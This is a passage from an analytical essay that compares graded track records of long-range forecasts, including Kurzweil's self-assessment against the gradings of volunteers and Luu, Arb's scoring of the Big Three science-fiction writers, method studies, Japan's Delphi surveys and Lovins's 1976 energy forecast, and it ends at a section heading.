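In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and three wrong, and added the first two groups to get 127, or 86 per cent. Earlier that year he had counted 108 predictions and credited himself with 102 of them, or 94 per cent. The journalist John Rennie reported that earlier tally in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010).

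Luu's 7 per cent and the 86 per cent cover different sets of predictions. Luu graded a list on Wikipedia that Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited as evidence when he repeated the 86 per cent in an article. The list draws on several books, and most of its predictions concern 2019.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong organised volunteers to grade predictions from the same Kurzweil book. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), nine people graded its statements about 2009, which he had split into 172 parts. They used a five-point scale from true through "cannot decide" to false, and allowed predictions two extra years to come true. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, graded the 2009 predictions separately. In 2020, another 34 volunteers graded 105 statements from the book about 2019.

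| Graders | Predictions | What counts as a hit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | Correct, or likely to be within a few years | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | Correct, or likely to be within a few years | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | For 2009 | True or weakly true | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | True or weakly true | 24% |
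| Luu | 59, most for 2019 | True in every part, as written | 7% |

(The volunteers' scores are shares of all the ratings they gave, which is close to the average share of graders who accepted a statement.)

Kurzweil's prediction about computer sizes shows how the gap arises. He predicted that by 2009 computers with high-resolution displays would come in four sizes: a ring, a pin, a credit card and a thin book. He graded this essentially correct, citing book-sized machines, a wrist computer and a music player not much larger than a credit card. Luu graded the matching item on his list as wrong, because the prediction named all four sizes and only the book-sized kind was in use. A volunteer using Armstrong's scale could reasonably have rated it "weakly true" or "weakly false".

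They split in the same way over translating telephones. Kurzweil had demonstrated a prototype in 2008, and several companies released phone apps for spoken translation in the second half of 2009. He defended his prediction by pointing out that he had written "commonly used", not that everybody would use them. Luu judged the version of the claim on his list wrong because the technology was close to hopeless in 2010 and still poor in 2022. The volunteers' extra two years would have helped Kurzweil, since the apps spread during that time.

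The score for the third example depends on how the predictions are counted. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list split this into two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. This gave Kurzweil a score of 50 per cent, all of it for predicting that local roads would stay mostly conventional. A grader who counted the passage once, as Luu's list did, would score it zero.

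Kurzweil also defended his category of "essentially correct" with a story from his own film, in which a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He argued that he would lose a bet on the date but his vision would still be right, since his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. That is a fair way to judge a vision, but people who plan around a forecast need the date. The category contains only 12 predictions, and without it he would still have claimed 78 per cent. Most of the gap between his score and the volunteers' 42 per cent comes from how he interpreted his own wording. Early in 2010, he defended the claim that three-dimensional chips were "commonly used" by saying that many if not most semiconductors were three-dimensional. By October he was saying this only of image sensors and tiny mechanical devices. Rennie cited a market survey that expected three-dimensional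 chips to make up about a quarter of the memory market and 6 per cent of the rest by 2015.

Luu objects to the volunteer gradings as well. He thinks adding up everyone's ratings produces a meaningless number, and prefers to average the ratings of each statement. By that method, only three of the 105 statements for 2019 (about 3 per cent) round to "true", but only 32 round to "false", and the other 70 fall in between. Averaging on a five-point scale gives a few dissenters a lot of influence. If 29 of 34 volunteers rated a statement 1 (true) and five rated it 5 (false), the average would be 1.59, which rounds to 2, so the statement would fail even though 85 per cent of the graders had accepted it. His criticism is stronger for the 2009 predictions, because few of those volunteers rated the whole list.

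Whichever method is used, Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did much worse than those for 2009. Karnofsky notes that 52 per cent of the ratings for 2019 were "false", and that false or weakly false ratings outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. The five statements that every volunteer rejected all concerned simulated presence or touch, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images. Karnofsky places Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine", too aggressive but with some notable hits. Armstrong called him an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing his own accuracy.

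Luu also complains that the correct predictions were dull. Two of the four were that the world economy would not collapse and that cochlear implants, already spreading in 1999, would be widely used by 2019. The bold predictions mostly failed, so he sees no reason to excuse a low hit rate because the author was being daring. Some volunteers' comments suggest a more useful pattern. In 2020, one observed that Kurzweil had expected far too much change in hardware and biology, while several of his software predictions, including those on speech recognition and neural networks, had come true within the previous few years.

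### Human-level AI by 2029

None of these scores include Kurzweil's most important prediction, human-level AI by 2029, because its date has not arrived. He made the prediction in 1999. In 2002 he bet Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which it must converse so well that human judges take it for a person.

Most of the experts quoted thought the date absurd. Rennie reported in 2010 that neuroscientists and AI researchers had objected that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to build such a machine. But experts did not agree on any other date. In a database of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, Armstrong and Sotala found that the experts' forecasts contradicted one another considerably and looked no different from those of non-experts or from past failed forecasts. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, which quotes that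 result, adds that published forecasts are probably biased toward early dates, because optimists are more likely to become experts in the field and optimistic forecasts are more likely to be published.

As of December 2026, Kurzweil's 2029 date looks much more plausible than his critics' doubts. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics and often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, although they remain unreliable at some ordinary professional work. Anyone who thought Kurzweil was wrong by a century was mistaken, but it is still unclear whether an AI system will satisfy the bet's elaborate rules by 2029.

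It is harder to say how much credit Kurzweil deserves. According to Rennie, he expected researchers to reach human-level AI by reverse engineering the brain, whereas the leading systems of 2026 learned mainly from huge amounts of text. Under Luu's rule, that error would not count against him. His description of 2019 was mostly wrong, so a reader who checked his timetable that year would have had good reason to discount the date for 2029. And when 95 forecasts contradict one another, some are likely to be nearly right by luck. Kurzweil can reply to the last point that he gave a reason, the steady fall in the cost of computing, and kept the same date for decades while others changed theirs or gave none.

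### Three science-fiction writers

Karnofsky wanted a sample of futurists who clearly weren't famous for successful forecasts. He chose the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because he vaguely remembered the phrase. They were famous for their stories, so he asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade only the predictions they made in essays, books and interviews.

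Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, searched them for predictions by software and by eye, and paid contractors to help score them. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, called the results not great but not terrible. The graders marked each prediction right or wrong, with a third category for ambiguous cases and near misses. They also rated its difficulty from 1 (generally known at the time) through 3 (a speculation in line with the trend) to 5 (a prescient claim with no trend behind it). Most of the predictions had no clear date and so would not meet the standard for a gradeable prediction, but Arb assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated ones.

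Karnofsky's tables give Asimov and Clarke hit rates of a little under half and Heinlein about a third. The tables leave out the few predictions for less than 30 years ahead. All three rates fall if near misses or ambiguous items count as misses.

| Predictions 30 or more years ahead | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, out of those clearly right or wrong | 23 of 52 (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
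| Right, out of all, including near misses and ambiguous items | 23 of 66 (35%) | 129 of 325 (40%) | 19 of 67 (28%) |
| Difficulty 4 or 5 only, clearly right or wrong | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

In a 1964 article, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, with a crewed expedition in preparation, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read books. He wrongly expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground and a slowly revolving transparent cube to show life-size ballet in three dimensions. Scientific American concluded in its report card on the article that almost every new technology takes longer to arrive than science-fiction writers imagine. It gave his large desert solar-power stations as an example and blamed economic and political obstacles for the delay.

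In 1964 Clarke correctly predicted that satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were. In 1949 he had expected robot explorers to be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. Karnofsky found Clarke's hits less impressive than Asimov's because many were predictions that progress in rocketry would be unexciting. Heinlein did badly on difficult predictions. He predicted outlandish feats of space travel, and got credit for saying that probably impossible things, such as time travel, would not happen.

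The bottom row of the table is odd. If the difficulty ratings worked, hit rates should fall as predictions get harder. Heinlein's did, but Asimov's stayed about the same and Clarke's rose. The samples are small, but hindsight may also have affected the ratings. The graders knew how things had turned out, and a claim that came true may look more prescient than an equally bold one that failed. Arb had no list of what informed people expected in 1964 to check the ratings against.

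Karnofsky concluded that the record "looks ... fine". The question matters to him because he argues that AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common reply is that nobody can foresee the distant future. He reasoned that if three writers guessing casually got close to half of their predictions right, people who spend thousands of hours on AI forecasts and state probabilities should be taken seriously. He had noticed similar hit rates elsewhere, including 45 per cent for *The Year 2000*, and thought that past forecasters had often been overconfident but not clueless.

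Luu accused Karnofsky of overstating how well the predictions held up. He thought many of the statements that Arb scored as "unambiguously right" were not predictions. One was a series of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport by making the results easier to predict. Another claimed that computers "may well" end up serving human creativity to the fullest, and a third that pollution would become more apparent with time. Luu also argued that such a vague record can't justify confidence in Karnofsky's current, precise forecasts. But he accepted that all three writers would do much better than the futurists on his own list even after stricter scoring.

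Heinlein's predictions show how far honest graders can differ. In 1997 a reader named Justin Rye went through Heinlein's forecasts for 2000 and judged them laughably inaccurate. In *Robert Heinlein’s Famous Predictions*, Wright went through the same forecasts in the same order and found them on the whole bold and accurate. Arb offered readers a few dollars for each mistake they found. One reader challenged the score for Heinlein's claim that a continent-wide radar network run by an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, which Arb had marked right, apparently because of autopilots. The data collector agreed to change the score to ambiguous, but the reader replied that the prediction was simply wrong.

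An attempt to grade predictions with language models has so far reproduced the disagreement. Jonny Spicer of the group Sage reran parts of Arb's method on a single newspaper article by Asimov, and in January 2025 Spicer (2025), in *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, asked readers whose record to grade next. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes the test, which used two OpenAI models to pick out the predictions and score them. Across runs on the same text, GPT-4o found anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions, while o1 found 12 to 17. In a representative run the model found ten of Arb's 14 predictions and gave seven of the ten the same score. Its scores were generally harsher than Arb's, and Spicer adjusted his instructions several times to bring the two closer, so some of the agreement comes from those adjustments. The test measures whether a model can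 imitate Arb's graders, but it can't settle whether Arb or Luu is right about what deserves a point. A model could, however, apply one rule to hundreds of books, which no human grader has done.

### What the scores say about motive

In Luu's audit, people who sell visions of the future predicted it much less accurately than people who don't, but the two groups also differed in nearly everything else that could affect accuracy. The futurists wrote about fields they did not know, looked further ahead, and phrased their claims more loosely. Nobody has graded *The Year 2000* by Luu's rule, so his single-digit scores cannot be compared with the 45 per cent Albright gave it. The volunteers who gave Kurzweil's 2009 predictions 42 per cent probably used the method closest to Albright's. Their score would put a leading popular futurist about level with Kahn and Wiener, but he was looking ten years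 ahead and they were looking 33.

A stake in the outcome did not always make forecasts worse. The Microsoft executives had more money at stake in the future of computing than any futurist, and they correctly identified the development that most threatened them. They were writing for colleagues who would act on the forecast, so a comforting mistake would have lost the company money. Kurzweil says he began forecasting for a similar reason, to time his own inventions, because most inventors fail by launching too early or too late. Forecasters do not face the same penalty when they write for the public. Singularity University charged $15,000 for a nine-day course, and its students paid on the strength of Kurzweil's timetable years before anyone could check most of it.

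Arb's three writers offer a rough test because they did similar work and were graded by the same people. Clarke, who campaigned for space travel, scored about as well as Asimov on predictions looking 30 or more years ahead, and better on the difficult ones. Heinlein, another space enthusiast, scored far worse. A sample of three shows only that advocates are not always poor forecasters. Advocacy may still distort forecasts about the cause itself. O'Neill's worst errors were about space colonies, Clarke predicted robots on Mars decades too early, and RAND's space panel was too optimistic about its own programme.

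The forecasters' motives are easier to see in how they graded their own work. On predictions for 2009 from the same book, Kurzweil gave himself 86 per cent, while two groups of outsiders gave him 42 and 30 per cent. Differences in knowledge of the future cannot explain a gap of at least 44 points. Some of the outsiders may not have known about obscure products familiar to Kurzweil, and a few may have been unkind. But nearly every doubtful reading he adopted favoured him. Yegge, who had no paying audience for his predictions, read Luu's review of them and the online discussion of it, and thought people had been a little too generous.

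## Large samples of forecasts compared by method

Grading the forecasts of one book or one author cannot separate the effect of the forecaster's motive from the effects of subject, method and time frame. A sample of several hundred forecasts from many sources might, if it contains enough forecasts that differ in only one of these respects. Mullins and colleagues came closest to this in a study for Open Philanthropy. They extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and found eight too vague to assess. They established the outcome of 435 of the other 761. Before their statistical tests, they dropped 12 of these whose dates were wrong by more than 23 years, which left 423. They recorded each forecast's method, time frame, subject, publication type, region of origin and the region it described.

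### Results by method and by publisher

| Method | Successes | Rate | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 80 | 48% | NASA; two United Nations reports |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 37 | 41% | NASA |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | *The Global 2000 Report*; United Nations; Club of Rome |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% | *Facing the Future*; *The Year 2000* |
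| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% | RAND's 1964 survey |

(Two further methods had only 15 forecasts between them.)

Quantitative trend analysis, which extends a series of measurements into the future, did significantly better than scenarios and expert opinion. Its lead over models and qualitative trend analysis could be due to chance. The rate barely varied with the number of years ahead, at 34 per cent for forecasts ten years ahead, 33 per cent for 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent beyond that.

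Mullins concluded that every method beat uninformed guessing, but in the table expert opinion scored below the 21 per cent that guessing would achieve. Mullins tested only whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, and took a failure to show this as proof that the method was better. The other four methods in the table scored clearly above 21 per cent.

The 30 per cent success rate for scenarios is weak evidence against descriptive scenarios. More than half of the 133 scenario forecasts came from one work, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's *Facing the Future* (1979), which had 19 successes in 76. Roughly 48 of the 133 were about the economy, the least successful subject, and these made up 53 per cent of all the economic forecasts. Results also varied widely within a method. Among the documents that extended quantitative trends, NASA's *Outlook for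 Space* had 19 successes in 28, while a United Nations report on agriculture had two in ten. A forecaster's motive also can't be inferred from the method, since Ehrlich wrote scenarios and Kurzweil extends trends.

Mullins gives no success rates by type of publication, but they can be calculated from the counts for each document. Government and intergovernmental bodies had 113 successes in 310 forecasts (36 per cent), industry organisations and associations 27 in 89 (30 per cent), and strategic analysis firms 12 in 32 (38 per cent). The differences are small, and the categories are a poor guide to motive. *The Year 2000* is the only work in the strategic analysis category. RAND is also a think tank, but it is grouped with industry organisations and associations, as is the Club of Rome, which sponsored *The Limits to Growth*. Without RAND's survey, that group would have 16 successes in 28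 (57 per cent).

The sample could not have contained much advocacy, because Muehlhauser accepted only documents whose authors had tried to say which events were more or less likely. He also preferred authors who wrote for a serious audience, such as a government agency. These criteria rule out writers like Toffler and O'Neill. The two Club of Rome reports come closest to advocacy. Four of their six forecasts succeeded, but six is far too few to judge by.

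One large forecaster in the sample, NASA, gains if people believe in the progress of space technology. Its two reports had 34 successes in 65 forecasts (52 per cent), against 118 in 366 (32 per cent) for the other documents. NASA may have done better partly because it was forecasting equipment it would build itself, such as relay satellites that could transmit at gigabit rates by 2000. RAND's space panel had a similar stake but predicted missions, such as a moon base, that depended on Congress for money.

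### Why the success rates range from 14 to 76 per cent

The same consultancy had earlier graded about 300 technology forecasts for the Pentagon. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested how method and eight other attributes affected accuracy, and found that only method and time horizon had a significant effect. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38 per cent of the forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those for 11 years or more. Under the same 30 per cent rule, Mullins found a success rate of 37 per cent for technology forecasts that all looked at least ten years ahead.

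The gap most likely comes from the choice of documents, because Muehlhauser had picked works that seemed careful. If so, that choice changed the result by 23 points, while the largest difference between types of publisher in Mullins's data is about seven points. Fye's team also found that government documents needed more interpretation than other sources but had similar success rates.

Kott and Perconti, who were the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory, report a much higher figure for their sample. They collected 81 forecasts about 2020 from five works written between 1991 and 2000: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of an Army planning project, and a war novel by Ralph Peters, an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all)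 to 1 (entirely true), so each forecast had four to ten judges. The average score was 0.76.

The rules were generous. A technology counted if any advanced country had a fully tested system, a product for sale or even an experimental version in use by 2020. It could have arrived at any time before then, whereas under Mullins's rule a forecast fails if the event comes much too early. For example, one forecast was for a laser-guided tank munition, but Soviet tanks had been firing laser-guided missiles through their guns since the 1980s. On the other hand, the paper came out in 2018, so a forecast that failed then still had two years to come true.

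Kott and Perconti chose not to compare the five sources. They thought it unfair to judge a novel by its accuracy, and they had cut O'Hanlon's long discussions of uncertainty when reducing his forecasts to plain statements. This is a pity, because the sources disagreed on specific points. O'Hanlon expected that neither laser weapons nor electromagnetic guns would be available on ground or air platforms by 2020, while Peters's novel has both on aircraft. A comparison would have shown whether O'Hanlon or Peters was right more often about the same weapons.

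The authors also had a stake in the result, since they ran a laboratory that depends on long-term research funding. They concluded that such forecasts can guide decisions about that funding, and their paper *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025) recommended the forecasts to NATO with the figure "76% or better". The higher figures depend on looser definitions of success. The 89 per cent figure, for example, counts any forecast that pointed to a field where research has advanced and continues, a test that O'Neill's power satellites might also pass.

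For support, they cite a 1981 study of mental health care in which 13 of 18 predictions (72 per cent) proved right after 30 years. Nine predictions were that something would happen and nine that something would not. Tossing a coin would have got about half of them right, and would have done at least as well as the forecasters about one time in 20.

In Kott and Perconti's sample, forecasts about sensing, communication and computing averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. Fye's team also found computers and robotics more predictable than other technologies, though it could not explain why, and Albright's judges saw the same pattern in *The Year 2000*. A fair comparison of forecasters therefore has to match their subjects, because an advocate who writes about computers has an advantage over a think tank that writes about transport.

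### Expertise and the effects of technology

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular field was unrelated. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

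Wise's findings are evidence against Luu's view that popular futurists fail because they know too little about their subjects. Luu looked at a few well-informed people who had been right, whereas Wise's sample included both right and wrong forecasts from experts and non-experts. But Wise's experts lived before organised forecasting began, and knowledge may matter more in a field such as computing, where a specialist can follow measured trends.

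Wise also found that people predicted the effects of a technology significantly less accurately than the technology itself. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on wide reading rather than a count, gives a similar impression. It describes futurists as good at judging what would become possible, but often too early in their dates and poor at foreseeing social consequences. Toffler wrote mainly about consequences, and the RAND panels mainly about inventions and their dates. Some of the difference in accuracy between popular books and think-tank lists would therefore appear even if the forecasters had equal skill and the same motives.

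### Japan's surveys since 1971

The Japanese government has the longest institutional record. About every five years since 1971, it has run a Delphi survey asking thousands of experts when they expect developments over the next 30 years, and it has later graded the results. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that expert panels judged about 70 per cent of the 4,320 topics in the first five surveys to have been realised, fully or in part. Yokoo worked at the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, which now runs the surveys.

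The graders did not compare the predicted dates with the actual ones, because it is often hard to determine the year in which something came about. Ignoring dates can greatly raise a score, as Gordon's review of the RAND survey showed. The Japanese figure also depends heavily on partial credit, as the gradings made roughly 20 years after each survey show (Institute for Future Engineering, *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, 2011).

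| Survey | Year of grading | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The institute attributes part of the decline to a change in the questions. Later surveys asked more often whether scientists would understand something or whether a technology would spread widely, and graders found the questions about spread hard to judge. But the experts were also too optimistic. NISTEP's *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey* shows that they expected about 80 per cent of the 1992 topics to be realised between 2001 and 2010. By the end of 2009, only 10 per cent had been fully realised.

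A topic could count as "partly realised" after very little progress. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey that came about more than five years early, all of them only in part. One is that human efforts would help bring the Earth's heat budget into balance, and another is that scientists would clarify the mechanism of ageing and apply the knowledge in therapy. Few people would have called either half achieved in 2009.

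The choice of topics also raised an early score. For the first grading, published with the 1992 survey, NISTEP checked 530 of the 644 topics from 1971 and found that 64 per cent had been realised or partly realised. It included every topic that the experts had expected to be realised before 1991, but later ones only if they had already come true. The share of all 644 topics would be about 53 per cent.

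The most recent grading, the institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), covers 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys. It again found that about 70 per cent had been fully or partly realised. This time the graders began with published evidence such as press releases, and consulted experts only where that evidence was inconclusive. They also included 147 topics from 1992 that earlier graders had marked unrealised, which should have lowered the score.

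Experts erred in opposite directions on two topics. Just before the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997, the experts in the sixth survey expected livestock cloning from body cells in 2015. Yokoo blames the Delphi method, which reports the middle opinion and so hides a minority who see a breakthrough coming. But the method also produced overoptimistic forecasts for preventing cancer metastasis, and the expected date kept moving later. The 1977 survey forecast prevention in 1993, the 1992 survey in 2007 or 2011, depending on the panel, and the ninth survey expected a drug by 2023.

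### Extending the trend as a baseline

For costs and performance, the usual baseline is the rule that the past rate of change will continue. Lafond, in *Forecasting Technological Progress*, reviews a decade of work at Oxford on models of this kind. They work with logarithms, because costs tend to fall by a similar percentage each year and not by a similar amount. If the logarithm of a cost falls by μ a year on average, then:

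Forecast cost after t years = cost today × e^(−μt)

A baseline also needs a margin of error, which has two sources. Each year brings a random deviation from the trend, of typical size K, and over t years these add up to a variance of K²t. The forecaster also estimates the trend from only m years of data, and that mistake grows with every year ahead, adding K²t²/m. So:

Typical error in the logarithm = K × √(t + t²/m)

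Suppose that a solar panel costs $1 per watt, that the logarithm of its price has fallen by 0.10 a year for 30 years, and that the yearly deviation is 0.15. These numbers are close to the real record up to the early 2010s. The forecast for ten years ahead is 37 cents. The typical error is 0.15 × √(10 + 3.3), or about 0.55, a factor of 1.7 either way. The true price should fall between 21 and 64 cents about two times in three. This calculation treats the yearly deviations as independent, but in practice they tend to persist, which widens the range.

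The baseline measures how difficult a prediction was. In this example, a prediction that the price would fall by more than half would have about a 71 per cent chance of being right if the trend continued. A prediction of a fall of more than four-fifths would have about a 13 per cent chance, so it would deserve far more credit if it proved right. Mullins compared the forecasts only with random guessing, and neither Kott and Perconti nor the Japanese graders used any baseline. The method doesn't work for machines that do not exist yet or for most social effects, because nobody can extend a trend for them.

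### What these samples cannot show

Muehlhauser searched for systematic gradings of long-range forecasts, found only a few, and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them. Vague wording is one reason. For example, the RAND panel's forecast of general immunisation counts as a miss if it meant a universal vaccine, but if it meant vaccines against several common diseases, it was already true before the panel met.

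Mullins's grading also distorted the results because it treated nearly every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2 per cent of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. This was close to the true figure of 58.5 per cent, but the forecast counted as a failure because the share had reached 55 per cent in 1985, just outside the permitted margin.

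Few of the forecasters stated probabilities, so Mullins left out anything they called merely possible and treated "likely", "probably" and "will" alike as firm predictions. A wrong forecast counted the same whether a cautious author had written "probably" or an advocate had written "will". The success rates therefore cannot show whether advocates are more overconfident.

The forecasts that graders could check may also differ from the rest. Mullins's team could not verify 326 of its 761 assessable forecasts, because it ran out of time or could not find good enough evidence. The success rate across all 761 would be 20 per cent if every unverified forecast failed and 63 per cent if every one succeeded. None of these studies counted the important developments that forecasters failed to mention, though Kott and Perconti consider such omissions more serious than the vagueness.

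Muehlhauser also doubted that the forecasters had much incentive to be accurate, because in most of the exercises he saw, nobody had planned to check the results. That weakens the assumption that descriptive forecasters try harder than advocates to be right, since neither group expected a penalty for being wrong.

Forecasters choose their own methods, extending trends when they have good data and consulting experts when they do not, so differences in accuracy between methods may only reflect differences in the questions. Advocates also choose their own subjects, so separating the effect of advocacy from the effect of subject requires cases in which advocates and others predicted the same quantity.

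## Cases where advocates and official forecasters predicted the same number

The fairest test comes from cases where an advocate and an official body forecast the same quantity for the same place and year. Graders have found computing easier to predict than transport or weapons, but in these cases neither side has the easier subject. The comparison can still be unfair if one side published much later and so knew more, or if the two made different assumptions about policy. Official bodies tend to publish projections that assume no change of policy, while many advocates publish plans that assume people will take their advice. Few cases avoid both problems, and most of those concern energy, population or raw materials.

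### American energy use in 2000

In October 1976 Amory Lovins, a physicist who represented the environmental group Friends of the Earth in Britain, described two futures for American energy in the journal Foreign Affairs. The "hard path" continued existing policy, with many more coal mines, oil wells and nuclear reactors. The "soft path" combined much more efficient use of energy with a rapid shift to renewable sources. The article, *Energy Strategy* (Lovins 1976), put the country's primary energy use in 2000 at about 95 quads on the soft path. A quad is a quadrillion British thermal units. Primary energy counts fuel before power stations turn part of it into waste heat. Lovins noted that most official projections ran from 130 to 170 quads.

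The true figure was 98.975 quads, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2007*. Lovins's forecast was 4 per cent too low, while the official range was 31 to 72 per cent too high. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) describes him as the exception among 1970s forecasters, nearly all of whom would have thought the actual figure implausibly low.

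Lovins had the advantage of writing three years after the 1973 oil embargo. Lane (1977), in *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000*, collected the main government, industry and foundation forecasts while working at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. He finished his manuscript in February 1976, so he could not have chosen them for their accuracy. The table adds the forecasts from autumn 1976 and a figure that Lovins later gave in the magazine *Rain* for what people like him had considered ample in 1972.

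| Forecaster | Date | Quads for 2000 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of the Interior | 1972 | 192 | +94% |
| National Petroleum Council | 1972 | 200 | +102% |
| Lovins and like-minded analysts | 1972 | 125 | +26% |
| Westinghouse, a maker of reactors | 1973 | 200 | +102% |
| Ford Foundation, three scenarios | 1974 | 185, 118, 100 | +87%, +19%, +1% |
| Energy Research and Development Administration, three cases | 1975 | 195, 174, 135 | +97%, +76%, +36% |
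| Lane's suggested range | February 1976 | 120 to 150 | +21% to +52% |
| Institute for Energy Analysis, two cases | September 1976 | 126, 101 | +27%, +2% |
| Lovins | October 1976 | 95 | −4% |

The advocates' 1972 forecasts were much closer than the government's, though still a quarter too high. By the autumn of 1976 the advocates had almost lost this advantage. The Institute for Energy Analysis, a research group at Oak Ridge working under a federal contract, published a low case of 101 quads a month before Lovins's article appeared. In *U.S. Energy and Economic Growth, 1975-2010*, Allen, Cooper and colleagues (1976) described their estimates as "in no sense 'normative'" and as what they believed was likely in a world without surprises. Lovins reported in his article that the institute thought the lower end of its range more probable.

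A descriptive forecast was at least as accurate as Lovins's, although its high case was off by 27 per cent. The Ford Foundation's most frugal scenario, published two years earlier, was closer still, but the foundation published it alongside another that was 87 per cent too high. In *A trip down the soft energy path*, a review written 40 years after his article, Lovins says that a scholarly study found his forecast to be the only accurate one among dozens of studies from the mid-1970s, but the table shows at least two others.

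The official forecasts were too high because the forecasters expected energy use to keep growing in step with the economy. The Interior Department extended the growth rate of the previous two decades, about 3.6 per cent a year. Extending the trend often works well for forecasting the cost of a technology, but here it gave nearly twice the true figure. After 1973, higher prices and new efficiency standards stopped energy use from growing in step with output.

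### Right totals and wrong causes

An accurate total can hide large errors underneath. In 1963 Hans Landsberg and colleagues at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, projected American energy use from 1960 to 2000. Their figure for 1980 was about right. Landsberg found out why when he went back to the study two decades later: energy use had grown faster than he expected until 1970 and much more slowly afterwards, and the two errors cancelled. They stopped cancelling after 1980. Craig and colleagues report that the projection for 2000 was 141 exajoules, 37 per cent above the 103 they give as the true figure. (An exajoule is slightly less than a quad.)

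Allen's low case has the same weakness. It assumed 245 million Americans in 2000, but the census counted 281 million. It also assumed the economy would grow about 2.1-fold from 1975, but it grew about 2.3-fold. Both errors should have made the energy forecast too low. But Allen and colleagues also expected energy use per dollar of output to fall by only a third, and it fell by about 40 per cent. With the true economic growth and the same assumption about energy per dollar, their forecast would have been about 111 quads, 12 per cent too high.

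In 1979 the economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices for 2000 that turned out to be about right, but still overestimated energy use by more than 60 per cent. They had based their estimate of the response to prices on past behaviour, and so missed how much energy better technology would save.

Lovins was right about the cause of the low total. He argued that insulation, better engines and similar "technical fixes" could roughly double the efficiency of energy use by about the turn of the century, with little change in how people lived. By his later account, the energy used per dollar of output had nearly halved by 2008, some years late. His forecast of the total was less exact than it looks, because his projected curve was flattening in the 1990s and about to decline, whereas actual use grew 1.7 per cent a year over that decade and happened to be near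 95 quads in 2000.

Lovins's forecast of energy sources was far off. Craig and colleagues put renewables at 26 per cent of his scenario for 2000, while the EIA table gives 6.3 per cent, almost all of it from hydroelectric dams, wood and waste. Wind and solar together supplied about 0.1 per cent. The scenario had no nuclear power, but reactors supplied 7.9 per cent. Coal, at 23 per cent, matched almost exactly. However, Lovins had wanted small, clean coal burners as a bridge to renewables, and the country mostly burned its coal in the large power stations he opposed.

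Lovins explains that his forecast of renewable growth was conditional on "aggressive support", and that federal policy was largely hostile to renewables for 32 of the next 40 years. He counts renewables as about 35 years late. He also admits one error, treating natural gas as scarce. The policy excuse is reasonable, but it applies to the total as well, since the soft path also assumed a "prompt and serious commitment" to efficiency.

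Lovins has described his article in two ways. Lovins and Lotspeich (1999) wrote in *Energy Surprises for the 21st Century* that critics had called him wildly optimistic for "predicting" the effect of efficiency. In a later review, he says the figure was "explicitly not a forecast". The original article supports the later description, since he wrote there that he was working backward from a strategic goal. But he can take credit for the total only if the scenario was a forecast, and in that case the renewables count against him. The scenario was roughly half right, which Lovins recalls would have satisfied the chief economist of the oil company ARCO, because it would be better than the rest.

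### Solar and wind power

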